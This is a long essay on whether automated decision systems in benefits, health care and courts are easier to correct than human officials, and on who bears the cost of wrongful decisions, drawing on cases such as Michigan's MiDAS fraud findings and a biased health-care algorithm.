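# Whether AI systems that are easier to correct than human officials shift who bears the burden of error

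## Two kinds of correction, and what it means to bear the burden of error

Benefit agencies, health insurers, courts and immigration offices decide who receives a pension, a treatment, bail or a visa. Officials used to make nearly all of these decisions, but institutions now give a growing part of the work to software, from simple point scores to systems that can read a whole case file. United States federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of artificial intelligence in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*).

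Scholars disagree about how mistakes will be handled when software takes over decisions from officials. Some expect institutions to find and fix them more easily, while others expect the people affected to have a harder time getting a wrong decision changed. The two groups often mean different things by "correction".

### One refusal, decided twice

In an invented case, a 52-year-old roofer injures his back and applies for a disability benefit. His file holds two letters from the same hospital. A doctor wrote in March that he could do desk work, but a surgeon wrote in September that he could no longer sit for more than twenty minutes. He qualifies on the basis of the September letter.

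Suppose an official with forty files on her desk decides the claim. She mistakes the September letter for a copy of the March one and refuses the claim. Now suppose the agency instead uses an *AI agent*, a system built on a language model that reads files, uses tools and carries a task through to a decision. Its instructions are to skip duplicate documents, and it treats any two letters with the same hospital reference number as duplicates, so it also refuses the claim.

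The roofer gets the same letter either way. The agency writes that the medical evidence does not rule out sedentary work and that he may appeal. The terms could be those in the US Social Security Administration's standard wording for refusal letters. The agency gives people 60 days to appeal in writing, presumes that a letter arrives five days after its date, and requires a good reason for a late appeal (SSA, 2022). Nobody mentions the September letter, so the roofer has to work out for himself which page the decision-maker overlooked. He finds an adviser at a charity, pays the surgeon for a new report, asks for a reconsideration, loses, and asks for a hearing. Fourteen months after the refusal, a judge reads the September letter and awards the benefit with arrears.

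During those fourteen months, the agency probably does nothing about the official. She made a slip, and the judge's ruling may never reach her. A manager could send round a reminder about duplicate letters, which some of her colleagues would read. With the agent, a tester might notice in the third month that the system discards letters with matching reference numbers. An engineer rewrites one instruction that afternoon, and from the next morning claimants in the roofer's position get the right decision. But the roofer still has to wait another eleven months, because nobody resubmits his claim, which the agent would now decide correctly.

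### Who starts each kind of correction

The engineer made a *system correction*, which changes the rule, model or instructions so that future decisions are correct. The judge made a *case correction*, which fixes one decision already made about one person. Only the institution can make a system correction, since it controls the software and the staff guidance. Case correction usually starts with the *affected person*, the person the institution's decision is about. In the American disability system, SSA's *Appeal A Decision* lists four levels of appeal, from reconsideration up to a federal court, and the refused applicant has to request each one.

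Four procedures help institutions make these corrections. In an *audit*, testers run a decision system on many real or invented cases to find patterns of error. In a *replay*, they run one past case through the same system again, unchanged or with one fact changed. For example, a tester could give the roofer's September letter a new reference number and see whether the refusal becomes an award. Replay requires the institution to have kept the version that made the decision, and Caputo proposes a dossier for each government AI system that would record its versions. In an *appeal*, the affected person asks someone to decide the case again. In a *reopening*, the institution reviews every past decision that a known fault may have affected, without waiting for each person to appeal.

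None of these can replace all the others. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Designing for Contestation*, draw on Australian administrative law to argue that reviewing individual decisions gives individuals redress but may not expose a fault built into an algorithm. They think auditing is better for that. Audits also have a limit, since one can find the duplicate-letter fault without getting the roofer any money.

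An institution can start case correction itself by reopening cases, but some British examples show how far this can lag behind the repair of the system. In these examples, officials had followed wrong guidance, and no algorithm was at fault. In July 2019 the UK Supreme Court widened the meaning of "social support" in one test for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) corrected the system fourteen months later, in September 2020, when it changed its guidance for new claims. It began to review old claims a year after that and finished in November 2025, five years after the system correction. Timms (2026), the responsible minister, told Parliament that case managers had by then reviewed 350,000 cases and made 48,000 payments of arrears, worth £270 million.

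DWP did not start every review itself, either. DWP's *PIP administrative exercise for MM* (2026) reports that the department wrote to around 275,000 people who might have gained from one part of the ruling and invited them to get in touch. About 4,800 asked for a review, fewer than 2 in 100. The people it wrote to were less likely to gain than those whose files DWP checked without being asked, so most of those who did not reply may have lost nothing. But anyone who was owed money and did not reply probably went without it.

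Who has to act to correct an error can depend on whether the records were kept. In April 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) began to reopen more than 200,000 cases of Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone, because staff had used faulty guidance on fluctuating earnings for ten years. It expects to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of around 25,000 carers. According to the UK Parliament's *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review* (2026), most carers don't need to do anything, because the department already has the information. For some older cases it may have deleted the records under data protection rules, and those carers will have to apply through an online form.

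### Five parts of the burden

The *burden of error* is the losses a wrong decision causes and who bears them. It has five parts, all of which appear in the case of a woman called Ms U in the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *An investigation into the Department for Work and Pensions* (2022). In 2012 DWP moved Ms U, who has paranoid schizophrenia, onto a new sickness benefit. Officials paid her the part based on her past contributions but failed to check whether she also qualified for the income-based part, which she did.

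The wrong decision cost Ms U about £80 a week for five years. She also missed free prescriptions and help with heating bills, which go only to people on the income-related part. A *wrongful refusal* denies someone a benefit, treatment or status to which they had a right. That person bears the loss from the first day and continues to bear it unless somebody notices the error. In 2017 a welfare rights adviser noticed the error in Ms U's case, and DWP then paid Ms U £19,832.55 in arrears.

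The *burden of proof* is the legal duty to establish a disputed fact. Whoever bears it loses when the evidence is unclear. In a benefit claim, the claimant normally bears it, though the law makes exceptions. If the roofer's judge had found the two hospital letters equally convincing, the roofer would have lost. Institutions can also informally shift the work of establishing facts onto people. DWP was legally required to look into Ms U's finances when it moved her, but its prepared answer to people who later asked for compensation was that they could have applied for the income-related part at any time.

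Researchers have studied *the effort of contesting* more than the other parts, under the name *administrative burden*. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, divide the burdens of dealing with the state into learning costs (finding out what exists and whether one qualifies), compliance costs (forms, documents, demands from officials) and psychological costs (stigma, stress, loss of control). They accept that many such burdens serve a legitimate purpose. They also argue that politicians often choose how much of the work falls on the state and how much on the individual, and can do so without much public notice. In an appeal, the institution pays for its staff and hearing rooms, and the affected person bears the rest. Some people can manage this far more easily than others, which is why Herd, Hoynes and colleagues (2023), in *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality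 in Policy Implementation*, treat these burdens as both a source and a consequence of inequality. Yaver, in the Roosevelt Institute's *The Full Costs of Our Health Insurance Maze*, extends the idea to private institutions, in this case American health insurers.

*The Importance of Assistance for Disability Benefits Claiming* (Friskney, Halliday and Macintyre, 2026) reports that most people in Britain whose disability claims fail drop out before a formal appeal. It also found that claimants who wanted help with the claim and could not get it were markedly less likely to receive an award than those who had help. This is a correlation, and people who fail to find help may differ in other ways. Still, it matches Ms U's history, in which nothing happened for five years until an adviser stepped in and DWP paid within weeks. Software used by claimants may lighten this part of the burden, and *Characterizing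 Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) sets out how AI agents working for citizens could lower all three costs.

*The loss during delay* is the damage that waiting adds to the missing money. Arrears repay the £80 a week, but they cannot undo the winters in which, by her adviser's account, Ms U could not heat her home or buy the food her illness required. The affected person bears nearly all of this loss. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that most Americans who appealed against disability refusals between 2008 and 2019 waited more than a year for a final answer. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2020) reports that 109,725 people died while waiting in those years, 1.2 percent of everyone who appealed, and that about 48,000 filed for bankruptcy between 2014 and 2019. It does not establish that the wait caused either.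 First decisions have since become quicker. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports the agency's own figure for the average initial claim, which has fallen by 40 days, or 17 percent, since 2024. That would leave the average near 195 days, before any appeal.

The last is *the cost of compensation*, which is payment for harm that arrears do not repair. The institution bears this cost if it pays; otherwise, the affected person is left with the harm. DWP refused to compensate Ms U. In 2018, when it was preparing to pay arrears to many others who had suffered the same error, its officials advised the minister against paying anything more, even automatic interest, which they estimated would cost about £4 million. Their reasons included cost, precedent and that the department had "already corrected our processes". They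 were thus using a system correction as an argument against fuller case correction. The Ombudsman disagreed and recommended an apology, £7,500 and interest on the arrears. DWP still reopened many cases, and later reported about 600,000 reviews and 118,000 payments of arrears, worth £613 million.

### Scoring formulas and AI agents

Researchers and courts have so far mainly documented *scoring formulas*, fixed rules or statistical models that turn a set list of inputs into a score or result, rather than AI agents that settle a disability claim from start to finish, as in the roofer's story. Simple data matching, in which a program compares two sets of records and treats a mismatch as a debt or a fraud, belongs in the same group. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) catalogues disputes over government benefits, including Michigan's automated fraud findings against the unemployed, Medicaid formulas in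 Idaho and Arkansas, and Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised debts by data matching. In The Star's *Trump's AI push raises red flags for poorest Americans* (2025), a care recipient named Dobbs recounts how a computer, rather than a nurse, set her hours of help at home, and how months of missed baths and bad food followed. In education, Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the 'decisions'?* (2021) describes Houston teachers who lost their jobs over a score whose workings the vendor kept secret, and British students whose 2020 exam grades came from an algorithm with no process for appeal.

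Language models have entered benefit offices mostly as assistants. GovTech reports on a pilot by Code for America, a non-profit, and the AI company Anthropic of tools that may help caseworkers answer policy questions and review eligibility documents. Officials at the US veterans' agency say AI will not replace their human claims processors, while a member of Congress says staff have complained that the claims technology produces incorrect information (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). One state agency claims that its system taught itself all the state's eligibility rules and cleared a huge backlog in a month, according to Ho, Martin and colleagues.

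A formula gives the same result whenever it gets the same inputs, and someone with access can see what each input contributed. An agent works from free text, and its answer can change with the wording of a document, the instructions or the version of the model. These differences affect correction, so each finding about formulas needs checking before anyone applies it to agents. The finding that claimants got no reasons and no notice probably applies to agents too, because institutions write the letters. Testers could reproduce a formula's error exactly, but they may not be able to do that with an agent.

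### The question and three views of it

A system can be easier to correct and still leave more of the burden of error on the people it judges. The roofer's agency repaired its agent in an afternoon but left him to absorb the lost income, supply the proof, do the paperwork and wait. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) holds, in a hypothetical welfare case, that an agency should not shift the costs of correction excessively onto the applicant, even where automation makes administration more convenient. The question is what happens to each of the five parts of the burden, and who carries them, when an institution replaces officials with a system whose faults it can find and fix more easily.

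Those most hopeful about automation base their hopes on system correction. Caputo argues that when an appeal reverses one of thousands of human adjudicators, the others carry on as before, whereas a court-ordered improvement to an algorithm applies to every case the system handles. Fewer people would then be wrongly refused in the first place.

Critics focus on people whom a decision has refused. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, cite reports of American states that used algorithms and failed to notify people of a decision, to explain it adequately or to tell them how to appeal. On this view, automation makes it harder to get an individual decision corrected, and people who cannot manage it are left with the loss.

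Others hold that even if an automated system rarely makes errors, a person may have a claim to a human decision, or at least to *human review*, in which someone checks the automated result before it takes effect or on appeal. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation partly provides for this. For certain decisions that a machine makes alone, Article 22(3) gives people the right to human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision.

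## The case that algorithms are easier to correct than officials

The best-known argument that algorithms are easier to correct than officials began as an argument about discrimination. The law forbids employers, colleges and courts to treat people worse because of their race or sex, but it is very hard to prove that a particular manager or judge has done so, because people lie about their reasons and often don't know them. In *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein (2019) argue that proof will be easier when an algorithm takes part in the decision, "or at least it should be, and can be made to be". Much of their argument also applies to other mistakes, such as a benefit formula that miscounts part-time earnings.

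### How the argument runs

Anyone who builds a machine-learning algorithm has to write down things that an official can leave unsaid. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that there are two programs. A *trainer* works through past records and produces a *screener*, which scores each new applicant. Before the trainer can run, its builder must choose an outcome to predict, the records to learn from and the facts about applicants that the screener may use. A firm that hires salespeople might choose revenue as the outcome. A lawyer who suspects discrimination can ask whether revenue was a reasonable choice and whose sales went into the records. If a manager hired the salespeople after a chat, the lawyer would first have to guess what the manager was looking for.

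Kleinberg and colleagues concede that reading an algorithm's code will not reveal what it will decide, and say that the only way to find out is to run it. But testers can run it as often as they like. In an interview with Chicago Booth, the business school where he then taught, Mullainathan imagines a regulator who puts a million résumés through a hiring algorithm and looks at the rankings. No personnel manager would review that many, and one who knew she was being tested would probably behave better than usual.

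The regulator can also run the same résumé twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. With a scoring formula, any change in the ranking must come from the name, though this isn't always true with a language model. The test doesn't work on an official, because she remembers the first résumé. Testers can also trace a gap between two groups to its source by varying what goes into the algorithm. The gap may come from the outcome the builder chose, the facts the algorithm used, or differences in schooling and income that existed before anyone applied.

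A repair to an algorithm applies to every later case as soon as the builder installs it. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) write that a common algorithm "may be easier to modify and fix" than a large number of officials are to retrain. They offer no evidence for this possibility, so the evidence has to come from Mullainathan's work with others.

Some corrections are possible for an algorithm but not for a human official. In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) imagine a city where half of all arrests of minority residents are false and none of the arrests of white residents are. A screening algorithm without information about race must count every arrest equally. With that information, it can learn that an arrest is a weaker sign of future crime for a minority defendant and give it less weight. They add that American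 discrimination law, which legislators wrote with people in mind, currently prohibits some such corrections.

The method works best on faults that a tester can find by comparing results. If changing a name changes the ranking, the tester knows something is wrong without knowing who deserved the job. To find a wrongful refusal, though, the tester has to know what the right decision was, and often nobody does. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe this problem in bail decisions. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court, so a tester can't tell from the records whether an algorithm that recommends his release is right.

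Researchers partly address this problem by using disagreements between judges. They take the cases of lenient judges and use the algorithm to choose extra defendants to detain, until the detention rate matches that of strict judges. Then they compare the crimes committed by the people still free in each group. According to Ludwig and Mullainathan, this comparison confirms that algorithms can predict risk much more accurately than judges. But it only uses outcomes for people whom some judge released, so it can't show that any particular person in jail would have come back to court.

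### Two studies of discrimination

In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) compares two studies he co-wrote. In the first, from 2004, he and the economist Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, a random half of which had distinctively Black names. They collected advertisements every day, faxed the résumés, set up telephone numbers with voicemail and waited for employers to call. It took months to get the first data point. Résumés with white names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black names.

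The second study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined an algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The researchers obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They also had the data behind the algorithm and the patients' medical records, so they could compare each score with how ill the patient was. The health system automatically put forward anyone who scored in the top 3 percent. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, which means Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

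The bias came from the outcome the builders chose to predict. They wanted to find the sickest patients, but they trained the algorithm to predict the cost of care, and the American health care system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Mullainathan told Chicago Booth that the bias disappears if one looks only at dollars, because Black and white patients with the same score cost about the same. Testing only how well the algorithm predicted cost would therefore have missed the bias.

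Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new versions of the algorithm on the same kind of data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the outcome was total cost and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers separately estimated that removing the disparity in the original algorithm would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

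Bertrand and Mullainathan could do little about what they found in their résumé study. An average across many employers doesn't show which firms are at fault, and Mullainathan reports that training people out of implicit bias has a modest effect at best. He and Ludwig wrote in 2021 that little had changed in the two decades since the study.

But the comparison is a bit unfair to people. The health researchers had a hospital's cooperation, while Bertrand and Mullainathan had to trick employers into revealing what they did. Their résumé experiment was an audit study, one of the workarounds that Obermeyer and colleagues say outside researchers resort to because most large-scale algorithms are proprietary. An outsider without access to an algorithm is therefore in much the same position as one studying a personnel office.

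Ease of correction also depends on ownership. One manufacturer could change the health algorithm for all its clients, but the résumés had gone to many separate firms. A closer human comparison to the algorithm would be a single agency whose thousands of officials follow one set of instructions. Such an agency can also rewrite its guidance, as the DWP did for disability claims after the Supreme Court's ruling, but every official then has to read the new guidance and apply it correctly.

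Agencies can also test human decisions statistically. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure unjustified disparities between groups, whether people or algorithms make the decisions. An agency could use it to find such disparities in its officials' past decisions, but it couldn't rerun those decisions with one fact changed to find the cause.

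### What became of the health-care repair

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identifies the seller as Optum, a health services company. The researchers and the manufacturer kept the existing data and training process but replaced the outcome with one that combined predicted health and predicted cost. Before the change, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Afterwards the excess was 7,758, or 84 percent lower.

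That test used stored data. In December 2019, Mullainathan wrote that his team was offering health systems free help to build an unbiased version and that there were "many takers". In the later Chicago Booth interview, he said the algorithm evaluates about 80 million Americans. He expected the repair to reach 50 million of them by the end of that year and probably the rest in the next. These are forecasts by one of the repair's designers. None of these accounts gives the number of health systems that switched or of Black patients who got a nurse as a result.

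In a news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Obermeyer says that rerunning an algorithm with another variable is easy and that the hard part is knowing which variable to use. Mullainathan recalls that five or six such algorithms, built by companies, non-profits and academics, all had the same fault. The data scientists had asked the health systems what to predict, and the health systems had given them the data they had, insurance claims. Neither side noticed that claims measure spending rather than sickness.

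The new outcome also corrects only the system, so a patient whom the old algorithm passed over in 2014 gains nothing from it unless someone goes back to her file.

### New York's release tool

Ludwig and Mullainathan describe another repair, one that was put into use. In New York City, a tool advises judges on whether to release defendants before trial. The version the city had used since 2003 showed signs of being *miscalibrated* by race, meaning that the same score stood for different levels of risk in Black and white defendants. Ludwig and Mullainathan's research centre, the University of Chicago Crime Lab, helped build a replacement, which the city introduced in November 2019.

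Under the old tool, 41 percent of white defendants and 32 percent of Black defendants got a recommendation for release. The new tool passed the calibration test and raised those shares to 83.5 and 83.9 percent. Better prediction explains only part of that increase, because the city also set new cut-offs, based on estimates of how many more people judges could release without more of them missing court. A tool that ranks defendants more accurately makes a generous cut-off safer, but people still have to decide where to set it.

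The tool only advised judges, who made the decisions. They received nearly identical recommendations for the two groups but released white defendants more often, by 3 percentage points. That gap doesn't prove bias by itself, because judges also see facts that the tool doesn't. It does show that the repair was limited to the advice. The new formula changed every recommendation on the day the city installed it, but a defendant benefited only if the judge followed the recommendation.

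### How hard officials are to correct

In *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022), Coglianese and Lai ask whether software would do a given task better than the officials who do it now. They object that critics of automation often compare it with a careful, fair official who has plenty of time. They treat the choice as one between two kinds of algorithm, because human habits of thought and official procedures are also sequences of steps that lead to a result. People forget things, get tired and favour evidence that fits what they already believe, and groups suppress dissent.

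They also say an agency shouldn't try unless it has enough money and expertise, a goal it can state with mathematical precision, and plenty of data that match the people it will judge. An agency that meets these conditions should compare the software with its officials on accuracy, speed, cost, consistency and how they treat the people concerned. Stating a goal that precisely is harder than it sounds. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that administrators usually work out what they value while choosing between particular policies. If they have to state their goals in advance, technologists may end up choosing whatever goal is convenient, much as the builders of the health algorithm picked spending.

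There is good evidence that officials are inconsistent. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that in New York City the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the least lenient fifth. In immigration courts, one study found that a ten-degree rise in outdoor temperature made judges 7 percent less likely to rule for the applicant. Another found that asylum judges' rulings depended on the cases they had just heard. These two findings each rest on a single study, so they are less secure than the gap between judges, which researchers have found in several settings. But if such effects are real, an asylum seeker has almost no way of proving that he lost his case because of one.

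Good management might still improve inconsistent officials, as the law professor Jerry Mashaw argued in 1974. Four years earlier, the US Supreme Court had held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that a state must offer people a hearing before it stops their welfare payments. Mashaw replied that management controls would protect claimants better than hearings. Unlike a hearing, which helps the person who asks for one, routine checks on officials' work can also help people who never appeal. People who favour algorithms because they are easy to audit make much the same argument.

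*How Much of What Quality?* (Mashaw, 1980) described how little the Social Security Administration did to correct its disability judges. The judges awarded benefits at widely different rates, and federal courts reversed or sent back nearly half of the refusals that reached them. Yet the agency's reviewers noted only fairly clear errors and did not return them to the judge responsible. Mashaw attributed this to politics: the judges were "too powerful to be subjected to intensive review", and Congress would not pay for much more checking.

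Mashaw tried to estimate the value of better checking. An average disability claim was worth about $30,000, and the agency spent less than $500 on deciding it. A gain of one percentage point in accuracy would be worth $300 a claim, enough to justify spending 60 percent more. Mashaw distrusted this calculation, because a benefit moves money from taxpayers to a claimant without destroying it. He also thought a wrong decision about a severely disabled person does far more harm than one about a borderline case.

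One remedy he considered was a grid that combined a claimant's age, physical capacity, education and work experience and gave a fixed answer for each combination. It would make decisions far more consistent, but a claim could depend on whether someone was 44 or 45. The agency adopted a softer version that officials could depart from in many ways. The grid was in effect a scoring formula on paper, and it made officials easier to correct by leaving them less to decide.

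For nearly fifteen years the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides appeals over benefits for former members of the US armed forces, ran the kind of check Mashaw had wanted. It picked 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft opinions at random, and a team of full-time attorneys reviewed them and wrote to the judge about any legal error before the decision went out. Because the selection was random, *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) could compare reviewed and unreviewed cases as in a clinical trial. Across nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016, it found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often courts reversed the Board.

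The Board nevertheless advertised an accuracy rate of 94 percent (Medical Xpress, 2019). David Ames, who co-wrote the study and once headed the review office, called it "an essentially arbitrary number". Internal records suggest that the reviews achieved so little because the Board's accuracy target worked against correcting errors. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the Board used the programme to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy. GAO found that the Board's later quality process still hadn't fully assessed the underlying causes of common errors.

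The study doesn't prove that judges can't learn, because the same judges wrote both the reviewed and the unreviewed opinions. If the attorneys' notes had made them better at their job in general, both groups of opinions would have improved and the comparison would have missed it. The records also suggest that managers wanted a good score, and such managers could just as easily choose a flattering test for an algorithm. Ames and colleagues think that neither courts nor internal management can fix the problem alone, and they recommend combining the two with oversight by the people affected.

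### Access, records and regulation

The scholars who call algorithms easier to correct attach conditions to the claim. Mullainathan writes that algorithms can reduce discrimination under "proper regulation", which "we do not currently have". He wants the law to make firms store the data they use to build and test an algorithm, as financial firms must keep records of their trades, and a well-funded agency with trained auditors to examine that data. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect.

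Ludwig and Mullainathan found these conditions largely missing from American criminal justice in 2021. Makers of algorithms, unlike makers of medicines, didn't have to run trials before selling their products. Agencies that bought risk tools often couldn't tell whether they worked, and defendants often couldn't examine them. One review of 19 tools used in correctional facilities rated their predictions as moderate at best, and in some places decisions returned to the old pattern within a few years. Ludwig and Mullainathan blame poor construction and weak rules for these results, and they still think a bad algorithm is easier to improve than a bad judge. But they say algorithms are easier to audit "given access to them", and the owner usually decides who gets access.

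Owners may prefer to allow some tests of their systems and not others. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, observes that vendors of hiring software routinely advertise that their products have passed bias audits. As far as he knows, none has let independent auditors test whether its product can identify people who will do the job well. When journalists tested one video-interview tool from outside, they changed one fact at a time, as Kleinberg and colleagues recommend. The same video scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face.

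A bias audit might never find a fault like that. Software that ranked applicants by tossing a coin would pass because it treated men and women alike, even though it turned away half of the best candidates. Similarly, a benefit agency that checks its refusals only for differences between groups could conclude that its formula was fair while refusing thousands of people who qualify. To find them, the agency would need to compare a sample of refusals with decisions it had good reason to think correct, for instance by having experienced officials examine the full files.

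Narayanan accepts that companies and governments have generally been willing to fix an algorithm when the problem was a discriminatory formula. Amazon scrapped a program that marked down women's résumés, and a British police force changed a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He doubts that any of this would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it. Campaigners have had much less success getting institutions to offer explanations and appeals to people an algorithm has judged. Explanations and appeals need staff, and saving on staff is a major reason institutions automate.

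## The case that automated decisions are harder to challenge

Critics of automation can accept almost all of the case for system correction and still object that the institution holds all the tools, from the stored data to the ability to rerun a case. A regulator with access to a hiring algorithm can run a million résumés through it, but an applicant rejected by the algorithm usually has only one short letter. To get a case corrected, a person has to find out that software was involved, obtain usable reasons, get hold of the rule, pay somebody who understands it, meet a deadline and then reach an official who can change the result. People can fail at any of these stages, however good the institution is at repairing its software.

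### Citron's argument

The legal scholar Danielle Citron set out this view in *Technological Due Process* in 2008, when most of the systems in question were plain rules in code. She starts from two protections in American law. When an agency decides about one person, *due process*, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, requires it to tell that person what it intends to do and to hear the reply. When an agency makes a rule for everybody, it normally has to publish a draft and answer the public's comments. Programmers who turn benefit law into code change the rules as they translate them, so in effect they make new ones, but nobody publishes the code for comment. The code also rarely comes up in a hearing about one claimant's facts.

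Colorado's benefits computer is her main example. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it, and it produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. A newspaper reported the problem in 2005, but the programmers took about two years to fix it.

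Citron describes a 60-year-old woman on food stamps who loses her flat, spends two weeks at her sister's and then sleeps on the streets. Federal law counts her as homeless, which could raise her benefit. The caseworker entering her details has to answer whether she is a "beggar", which neither federal nor state policy required. The computer then doesn't class her as homeless. The caseworker may have misunderstood the stay with her sister, a programmer may have excluded anyone who stays with relatives, or the answer about begging may have counted against her. She can't tell which, so she doesn't know whether to bring proof of where she slept or to challenge the rule.

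An *audit trail*, a record of the facts and rules behind each step, would have told her, but Colorado's computer kept none. Officials also could not get a list of the people it had refused or cut off, which they would have needed to reopen those cases after a repair.

### How Michigan produced fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud among unemployment claimants. Some of the accused sued the companies and officials behind the system, and a federal judge in the case described how it worked (Lawson (2020), in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*).

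MiDAS compared benefit records with the wages that employers reported each quarter. The agency asked employers to break the wages down by week. If an employer didn't, the software divided the total equally among the quarter's thirteen weeks. Suppose a woman earns $650 a week for six weeks, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining seven. Her employer reports $3,900 for the quarter. The software turns this into $300 a week for thirteen weeks, so she appears to have earned wages during the seven weeks she was out of work.

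The software then flagged her case and sent a questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally given false information and why she believed she was entitled to benefits. The second question had eight possible answers. If she chose "I needed the money", MiDAS recorded intentional fraud, even if she had denied giving false information. It did the same if she answered that someone else had filed her claim or reported for her. If she didn't reply within 10 days online, or 14 by post, it recorded fraud by default.

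The agency could then demand repayment of the benefit, a penalty of two or four times that amount, and interest of 1 percent a month. It took unpaid sums from tax refunds and wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff, was billed $7,095 for benefits and $28,380 in penalties. Others lost homes and cars or went bankrupt (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

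Accounts differ on how many people were involved. MiDAS produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases before the agency switched off automatic findings in August 2015, and an initial state review found that 93 percent of the cases it examined were wrong (Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017)). InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* applies that figure only to findings that no human had reviewed, though writers often quote it as the error rate of the whole system. By the same account, the state had by then confirmed more than 20,000 false findings out of about 50,000 and was still checking. Carr's later figure is about 40,000 people wrongly accused.

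The state refunded money it had taken, but compensation for other harm took longer because the accused first had to establish that they could sue for it. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that they could (Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022)). The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Carr reports that the money goes to about 3,000 people, a small fraction of those accused. Eligibility depended partly on when the state first took a person's money (Michigan Public (2022)).

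### Finding out that software was involved

Many of the people MiDAS accused didn't know about the accusation, let alone the software. The system reviewed six years of claims, so its notices often went to people who had stopped collecting benefits long before and had no reason to check their online accounts. Those who had chosen paperless contact got a generic email that asked them to log in but didn't mention fraud. When the post office returned letters as undeliverable, the agency didn't update its records, and MiDAS kept sending letters to the same addresses.

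In Britain, couples could learn that the Home Office was investigating their marriage without learning that an algorithm had helped select them. The department uses this tool to pick out possible shams among couples who plan to marry or form a civil partnership. According to Legal Action Group, the legal charity Public Law Project tried from 2020 to 2022 to find out how the tool worked. An equality assessment showed that it relied on eight criteria, but the Home Office had blacked out most of them. The visible ones included the couple's age gap and their shared travel arrangements.

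The charity asked for more information in February 2021, and waited nearly eight months for an answer to its request for an internal review. It then learned that the tool was a *random forest*, a machine-learning model that combines the results of many decision trees, and that officials were still concerned about bias in the past cases used to train it. In early 2023 the charity threatened legal action, and the Home Office disclosed that the tool now had six criteria. It didn't explain when or why it had dropped two, or whether the known ones were still in use. It also wrote that staff had checked every flagged couple by hand since "at least the end of 2021", although the earlier assessment had suggested that they didn't check them all.

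These changes may well have improved the tool, but each update made the charity's information out of date, and a couple flagged in 2020 would need to know how the tool worked in 2020. Being able to correct software quickly also lets an institution replace the version that someone is trying to challenge.

### Getting reasons and the rule behind them

Cahoo's case shows how little an official notice can explain. The agency sent her two notices on the same day with the same title and form number. It told her in one that she had left her job voluntarily and in the other that she had intentionally misled it or concealed information, but in neither did it explain why it thought she had done so deliberately. Lawson notes that such pairs of notices didn't refer to each other and often had different case numbers. Carr writes that when lawyers began to contest the findings, neither the agency nor the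 state could offer evidence for them.

Someone who is given reasons for an automated decision may still need the formula behind it to challenge it. Idaho's Medicaid programme used a formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When people whose budgets had fallen asked how it worked, the state called it a trade secret and refused to disclose it. They got the formula only by suing. In 2016 the federal judge in their case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, held that the tool was so unreliable that it violated due process. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* reports that a woman with severe physical disabilities described, at a January 2024 workshop, how hard it was to challenge the Idaho agency's decisions after it adopted an automated process for assessing need.

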